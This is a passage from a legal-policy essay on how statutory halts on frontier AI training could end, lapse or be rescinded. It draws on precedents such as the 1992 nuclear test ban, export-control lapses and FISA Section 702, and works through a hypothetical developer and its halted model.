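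The permanent ban on superintelligence would remain after the pause ends. A developer might wait two years for rules on advanced AI and then find that its next model counts as superintelligence, which no charter can allow. The bill has no procedure for lifting the ban, so Congress would have to pass another law even if researchers learned how to build such systems safely.

Sanders had already used an end condition of that kind in the data center moratorium he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that it would last until Congress enacted comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it. The moratorium would therefore be unlikely to end by accident, but 41 senators could keep it in place indefinitely by filibuster, even if Congress or the agencies had adopted good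 rules in the meantime.

The September bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar told reporters that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department's help, but the reported end condition does not depend on reaching one.

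### A ban that any foreign test could lift

A law can also end a halt if another country continues the halted activity. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a spending law that contained an amendment by Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell. The amendment halted American nuclear tests for nine months and then allowed a limited number, mainly to improve the safety of existing weapons. After September 30, 1996, it banned underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date," in which case the ban would end.

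India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan followed on May 28 and 30. These tests ended the American ban on testing, although they had little bearing on whether the United States needed to test. No official had to certify anything, and the law had no provision for restoring the ban if the testing stopped.

The United States did not respond with a test of its own. President Clinton had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and still wanted the Senate to approve it, but the Senate refused in 1999. He imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan under a different law. But the 1992 ban no longer restrained his successors, so it was not an obstacle when President Trump announced in October 2025 that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

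A similar clause would work much worse for AI. Only the government tests American nuclear weapons, so Clinton could continue the halt by not ordering a test. But private companies train AI models, and if a foreign training run automatically lifted a legal ban, they could restart immediately and the President might have no power to stop them. China's own law might contain a matching clause, in which case the American restart would allow Chinese companies to restart too.

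The phrase "a foreign state" also lets any one country end the halt by training a forbidden model. Suppose 20 countries could each train such a model, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them ends the American halt is 33 percent in the first year and 70 percent over three years. If only one named rival counts, the three-year chance is about 6 percent. A training run is also easier to hide, and easier to allege falsely, than a nuclear explosion, which other countries can detect because it shakes the ground.

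The statute still needs some response to cheating. A rival has less reason to keep its promise if it knows the United States will maintain the halt regardless, and Congress is unlikely to accept a halt on those terms. A better clause would let the President suspend all or part of the halt after certifying that a named country had trained a model large enough to matter. That country would first get 30 days to stop and admit inspectors, unless waiting would be dangerous. The suspension would expire after, say, 90 days unless the President certified that the breach was continuing, so that one violation would not permanently end the arrangement.

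### Leaving an international halt

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would make leaving a halt much harder than the 1992 law did. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would have unlimited duration, but a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests.

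During those 12 months, the withdrawing country has to help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves, so in practice withdrawal would not free it from the halt. It must move its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory, or disable them permanently. If it refuses, other members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

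The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice to withdraw, shows why a drafter might want stricter terms. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day's notice to withdraw, and it tested a bomb in 2006. But the draft would require a withdrawing country to give up its most valuable computers under the supervision of partners it no longer trusts. Governments may refuse to join an agreement on those terms, or hide chips before joining.

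Under the draft, a country that takes military or other protective action must publish its conditions for stopping, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended. The draft has no comparable test for when AI development can resume. Members would hold a review conference every three years. Changing the agreement would require consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block a relaxation of the halt.

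MIRI's researchers want to postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they think could take decades. They also cite a 2025 public statement that called for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in." Those are sensible goals, but a statute would have to turn them into decisions that somebody can make. A scientific panel could vote on whether there is consensus on safety. An act of Congress would be more convincing evidence of public buy-in than an opinion poll.

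A 12-month notice period also has to fit American law. Suppose Congress carries out the agreement with a halt that expires on December 31, 2031 unless a new law extends it. If the vote fails that December, American companies can resume training on January 1, but the United States remains bound by the agreement for another year. Congress should therefore vote on an extension at least a year before the halt expires, so that the President has time to give notice if it refuses. Congress would also have to decide whether a President can withdraw without its approval. A 2023 law bars the President from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, though no court has tested it.

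### When officials lift a halt too soon

Pressure to end a halt usually comes from people who are losing money. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling until November 30. Sen. Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, blocked President Obama's nominee for budget director to push the administration to lift the suspension. The department ended it on October 12, seven weeks early. It published its reasons, citing new safety rules, so outsiders could judge whether those rules or Landrieu's pressure better explained the decision.

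Courts give little protection against lifting a halt too early. A halted developer can sue because the order costs it money. Someone who fears that Tern will cause a disaster would probably lack standing, since a general fear of future harm is not the concrete injury that federal courts require. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress and the public might learn that a halt had been rescinded only after the model was running again.

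Section 216 of a 2017 sanctions law is a better model. It sets the waiting period described earlier for easing certain Russia sanctions, which increases from 30 to 60 days if the President's report reaches Congress between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away. The President must state in the report whether a significant change in policy toward Russia is intended and, if so, describe the change, its expected effect on national security and the original purpose of the sanctions.

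The Treasury Department used this procedure in December 2018, when it proposed lifting sanctions on Rusal, an aluminum company, and two related firms. Oleg Deripaska, the Russian billionaire who controlled them, had agreed to reduce his ownership and give up control. The House voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions, but in the Senate a resolution to block the move got 57 votes, three short of the 60 needed to advance. Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019, but because of the waiting period, the administration had to defend the deal before it took effect and members' votes were put on record.

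A halt statute could require a similar report before the Secretary rescinds a final order. The report should identify the original danger, the evidence that it has passed, any disagreement from the Under Secretary for AI Security, and anything the developer has promised the government in return. If the Under Secretary agreed in writing that the danger had passed, the rescission could take effect at once, so that a company that had genuinely fixed the problem would not have to wait for Congress. Otherwise the Secretary would have to wait 30 days, during which the developer could run the model only on an isolated network.

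The Secretary could avoid this report by letting the order lapse. The duty to report should therefore also apply when the Secretary does not plan to renew the order, with the report due at least 15 days before it expires. Congress could not keep the order in force by objecting, but the statute could let the second certifier proposed earlier renew it once, for 30 days, on a fresh finding. That would leave time to find out why the Secretary had not renewed it.

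## When the statute itself expires

A sunset clause can end the halt power before anyone needs it. Neither House bill has one, but a sponsor might add one to win votes, because it would restore some of the control that Congress lost in *Chadha*. A President who likes the power can veto the repeal of a permanent statute, but if the statute expires, 218 representatives or 41 senators can end the power by refusing to renew it.

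Most temporary laws have a record that members of Congress can judge by the time they expire, but a dormant law may have none. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that the country needs a halt. The chance of needing none in the first five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so at the first renewal Congress would probably vote on a power that nobody had used.

Five years without a halt would be weak evidence that the country doesn't need the power, though some members would draw that conclusion. Suppose a member initially thinks the annual chance of a halt is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent. Five years would pass without one 59 percent of the time at the higher rate and 95 percent of the time at the lower. The member's confidence in the higher rate should therefore fall only from 50 percent to 38 percent (59 ÷ 154). If models have become much more capable since the law passed,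 the quiet years are even weaker evidence. The power may also have worked without an order, because developers repaired dangerous models to avoid one.

### Powers that nobody had used

Legislatures have treated unused powers inconsistently. In 2004 Congress allowed intelligence surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects in the United States even if officials could not link them to any group. By 2019 the government had never used this "lone wolf" power, but officials wanted to keep it. Congress had renewed it several times, always together with surveillance powers that agencies did use. It expired with them in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal and President Trump threatened a veto.

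After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Canada's Parliament allowed police to detain people to prevent a terrorist attack and judges to compel witnesses to testify before any trial. By 2007 police had never used the first power, and the only order under the second had not led to a hearing. Opponents argued that the powers had done nothing against terrorism, and the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 to let both expire. Parliament brought them back in 2013.

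Congress could require the Commerce Department to run a drill every year, so that members have some evidence when they vote on renewal. Officials would work through a hypothetical case, from an auditor's first warning to a signed finding, with outside lawyers acting for the developer. The department would report to Congress how long each step took and what went wrong. It should also report every real referral, including those that did not lead to an order. Members would then know whether the system worked, though they would still have to estimate how likely they were to need it.

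### Popular laws that lapsed anyway

A statute can expire despite a good record and broad support. From 2007 the federal government required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program for two years. Sen. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a quick Senate vote shortly before the summer recess, and the program expired on July 28 (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023).

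The lapse affected about 3,300 plants, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. The agency in charge could no longer inspect them, make them report their chemicals or enforce their security plans. It could only encourage them to keep their protections in place. A month later, Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) reported that screening of people for terrorist links had also stopped. Two years after the lapse, Congress had still not restored the program.

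The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits for sharing information about hacking threats, has lapsed twice, and Congress has extended it only for short periods. Its ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. In November, Congress extended it to January 30, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, noted that the White House wanted ten more years but some members of Congress resisted. The act lapsed again for four days before Congress renewed it until September 30, 2026, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026).

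A stopgap funding law then moved the date to December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend the act's protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Paul, who now chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, says any long renewal must include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

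The first lapse seems to have done little harm. The government planned to keep its platform for exchanging threat information running, and Computer Weekly reported that the effect on sharing appeared limited. The February renewal was also retroactive to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

Retroactive renewal would do much less to repair a lapse in a halt statute than in an information-sharing statute. Companies willing to share information can keep doing so during a lapse, and Congress can protect them afterwards. But a developer that wants to use a halted model would switch it back on, and a later law could not undo what the model did. The Constitution also bars Congress from making an act a crime after the fact, so executives who restarted a model during the lapse could not be prosecuted for it under the renewed statute.

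### How export controls outlived their own law

The Export Administration Act, which has expired, let the President control exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its predecessor dated from 1949, and Congress renewed that law seven times between 1951 and 1965 with few changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2010). Congress wrote a new version in 1979. After the Cold War, members who thought the controls hurt American business could not agree on reforms with members who thought loosening them would endanger the country.

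The Export Administration Act of 1979 expired in September 1990. President George H. W. Bush kept its regulations in force under IEEPA, the emergency law behind the tariffs in *Learning Resources*. IEEPA requires the President to declare a national emergency over an unusual threat, and Bush cited the act's expiry as that threat.

| Period | Legal basis for most of the controls |
|---|---|
| September 1990 to March 1993 | Emergency powers |
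| March 1993 to August 1994 | Temporary extensions of the 1979 act |
| August 1994 to November 2000 | Emergency powers |
| November 2000 to August 2001 | Another temporary extension |
| August 2001 to August 2018 | Emergency powers |
| Since August 2018 | The Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date |

Emergency powers supported the controls for nearly 26 of the 28 years after the act first ran out in 1990. Exporters still needed licenses, but IEEPA left gaps. Enforcement agents lost their police powers and had to become special deputy U.S. marshals to get them back. IEEPA did not clearly protect the confidentiality of companies' license applications, and it did not let the President preserve the old act's general ban on court review. Its penalties were also much lower until Congress raised them in 2007. The Senate Banking Committee's report *The Export Administration Act of 2001*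 (2001) called IEEPA "a poor instrument" for maintaining the controls indefinitely.

Congress tried to replace it. In September 2001 Sen. Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican, told the Senate that there had been 12 attempts to change the law since 1994, according to the Congressional Record's *Export Administration Act of 2001*. The Senate passed his bill 85 to 14 that week. House committees amended their own version over the administration's objections, and it went no further. Because licensing continued under emergency powers, members were under little pressure to agree. Even after Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, presidents continued to renew the 2001 emergency.

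If the halt statute expired, the government would have to rely on weaker powers. IEEPA might not let a President stop an American training run. Commerce could use the 2018 act to send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, but that letter did not stop the company from training new models.

The substitute would also lack the halt statute's protections, because a letter needs no public finding, hearing or end date. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act includes a clause that makes it the only route for halting a model over catastrophic risk. If the whole section expired, members who had wanted the sunset to restrain the President would have removed the restraints along with the power. Keeping only that clause would be worse, because no federal agency could then stop an imminent AI catastrophe. Congress should let the clause expire with the power but permanently require publication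 and a time limit for any federal order that takes an AI model offline.

### A surveillance law that expired while surveillance continued

A law can also include a savings clause, which keeps existing orders in force after the law expires. The most important recent test of such a clause concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target, under procedures that a special court approved for up to a year at a time.

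Congress extended Section 702 twice in April 2026, first for ten days and then until June 12. Talks on a longer renewal broke down over one of President Trump's appointments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026), and the authority lapsed for the first time since 2008.

The surveillance continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the savings clause keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until its own expiry date, and the court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. The clause also preserves the court's oversight, its power to enforce the government's demands and the companies' protection from lawsuits.

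Sen. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, was less confident that the clause would hold. Before the lapse, he predicted "high-stakes litigation" and saw a real possibility that some collection would stop, News From The States reported. A 2008 ruling favors the government. After an earlier surveillance law expired, the special court held that a similar clause kept the government's demands on a communications company binding and let the court enforce them.

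The savings clause prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also gave Congress less reason to hurry. By the Brennan Center's calculation, the clause probably allows collection until March 17, 2027. In mid-November lawmakers still had not decided whether to include a renewal in the defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government had obtained its latest one-year approval only about a month before the original April deadline. A Secretary of Commerce who expected the halt statute to expire could likewise issue orders shortly beforehand.

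### Whether sunsets lead to real review

Researchers disagree about how useful temporary laws are. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) challenges the assumption that laws should normally be permanent. When lawmakers face a new risk with little information, a temporary law lets them act now and decide again when they know more. It also means that the law's supporters, rather than its opponents, must win the next vote. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) presents such laws as especially valuable for regulating innovation, where the facts change quickly.

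Rebecca Kysar was more skeptical in *Lasting Legislation* (2011). She argued that each expiry date gives interest groups another chance to influence a law and legislators another chance to collect campaign money from them. Congress extended a tax credit for corporate research more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Renewal votes on a halt statute would attract similar lobbying, mostly from AI companies, because they have far more money at stake than anyone who might benefit from a halt.

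American states have tried sunsets on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states adopted the idea within a few years. By 1990 about a third of those states had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a great deal of legislators' time, and most agencies survived. The reviews may still have been useful, because an agency can improve its work to survive one, but many legislatures evidently did not think the improvement was worth the effort.

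Congress has extended some expiring laws routinely and made real changes to others. It renewed the 1949 export law seven times, largely as a matter of routine. But when Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act expired on June 1, 2015, Congress restored it the next day with a ban on the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden had revealed that program two years earlier, so members had a specific problem to fix, and the expiration date gave them a deadline.

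The 2024 renewal of Section 702 codified the FBI's internal rules for approving searches of Americans' data. According to the FBI, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The new law doesn't explain the whole drop, because the FBI had already tightened its rules while the renewal was in doubt. Pressure from the approaching deadline may have contributed to that tightening too.

A sunset seems to work best when the power has been used and outsiders have learned how it was used. A dormant halt statute may meet neither condition. The government argues for Section 702 by saying that the program contributes to more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefings, and supporters of a dormant statute could not make a comparable argument. A sunset would still give Congress a reason to update an old definition of a dangerous model, but only if members treated the deadline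 as an occasion to revise the law.

Lawmakers usually add expiry dates when they are responding to a crisis. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws around the world, found that sunset clauses and mandatory reviews were uncommon except in measures adopted during the COVID-19 pandemic. A law passed to prepare for a crisis has no natural end date, unlike one passed during a crisis, which may well deserve to end when the crisis does.

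### Choosing a sunset or doing without one

If the statute has no sunset, the power cannot lapse by accident, but a President can veto its repeal. A long sunset lets a later majority end the power by not renewing it, though for AI even five years is long enough for the statute's definitions to go badly out of date. A short sunset forces Congress to revisit the definitions but creates more chances for an unrelated dispute to end the power. A very short sunset can also leave little time for review, as the cyber law's recent extensions of less than a year each show.

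Drafters usually give the expiration date too little attention. The chemical program expired just before a summer recess and the cyber law at the start of a shutdown. The date in the running example, December 31, 2030, is also a poor choice, because a new Congress takes over three days later and any unfinished renewal bill would have to be reintroduced. May 31 of an odd-numbered year would be safer, because the new Congress would have had almost five months to work and neither the summer recess nor the usual September funding deadline would be close.

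Congress could instead require regular reviews without an expiry date, but a review without consequences is easy to ignore. For decades, Congress ignored the requirement that it review national emergencies every six months. The Senate's 2001 export bill attached a consequence to its review. The bill's powers would have ended on September 30, 2004, unless the President sent Congress a report on how the system was working and either proposed reforms or certified that it needed none. A clause like this would comply with *Chadha* because the law itself would set the condition, and meeting it would not require a later vote in Congress.

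Making the statute's survival depend on a presidential report suits a power the President wants to keep, but a President who disliked the halt statute could let it expire by not sending the report. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, should therefore write the review. It can investigate whether the statute still covers the right models and publish the results a year before any sunset, though it cannot issue or extend a halt.

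The powers need not all expire together. Congress could permanently authorize the government to stop one named model for up to a year, under 90-day orders that require fresh findings. The powers to halt the whole industry, or to keep one model off for more than a year, could expire after about six years. If Congress then failed to renew them, the government could still respond to an immediate danger, but it would lose the powers that could do the most damage if a President misused them.

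### When the statute expires on day 60

In a variation on the example of Halden, the invented developer, and its model Tern, the Secretary issues the 90-day final order on November 1, 2030. The order should run until January 30, 2031, but the statute expires on December 31, day 60, and Congress has not renewed it. The statute's wording determines what happens to the remaining 30 days.

| What the statute provides | What happens to Tern |
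|---|---|
| Nothing about existing orders | Halden can probably switch it back on in January |
| Existing orders continue until their own end dates | It stays off until January 30, and nobody can renew the order |
| Existing orders continue, and the Secretary can keep renewing them | It could stay off for years under a power that Congress let expire |
| The whole statute stays in force until the last order ends | It stays off, and the Secretary can also issue orders against other models |

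Even without a savings clause, the government could punish violations committed before the statute expires, because a general federal law preserves penalties already incurred under a temporary statute. If Halden's staff secretly ran Tern on December 20, prosecutors could bring a case in January, but if the staff waited until January 2, they would probably have broken no law.

A clause that continues existing orders must also preserve the rules that govern them. Otherwise, Halden might repair Tern on January 5 and find that no official still has the authority to rescind the order. The clause should keep in force Halden's right to apply for rescission, its right to sue, and the penalties for disobeying the order.

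It should also cover cases still pending when the statute expires. Suppose the Secretary serves another company with a provisional order on December 20. The order could last until February 3, but the Secretary could not issue a final order after December 31. The second model would go back into use even if the evidence against it was overwhelming.

Keeping the whole statute in force until the last order ends would solve both problems without requiring Congress to pass a law during an emergency. But it would let a Secretary postpone the sunset by renewing one order against a minor model. The extension should therefore apply only to cases that began before the sunset.

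For those cases, a reasonable limit would be one renewal of up to 90 days, based on a new finding. Tern could then stay off until April 30, 2031, which would give the Congress that takes office on January 3 nearly four months to pass a new law. A Secretary could still exploit the rule by signing a final order on December 30 and renewing it once, which would keep a model off until June 28. That risk is tolerable because the Secretary would need a provisional order already in place and a finding that could withstand a court challenge.

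If Congress had still not acted by the end of April, Halden could restart Tern even if the model was as dangerous as before. Commerce might be able to use export controls to keep Tern from foreign users, but it would have no authority under the expired statute to stop Halden's American staff from using the model.
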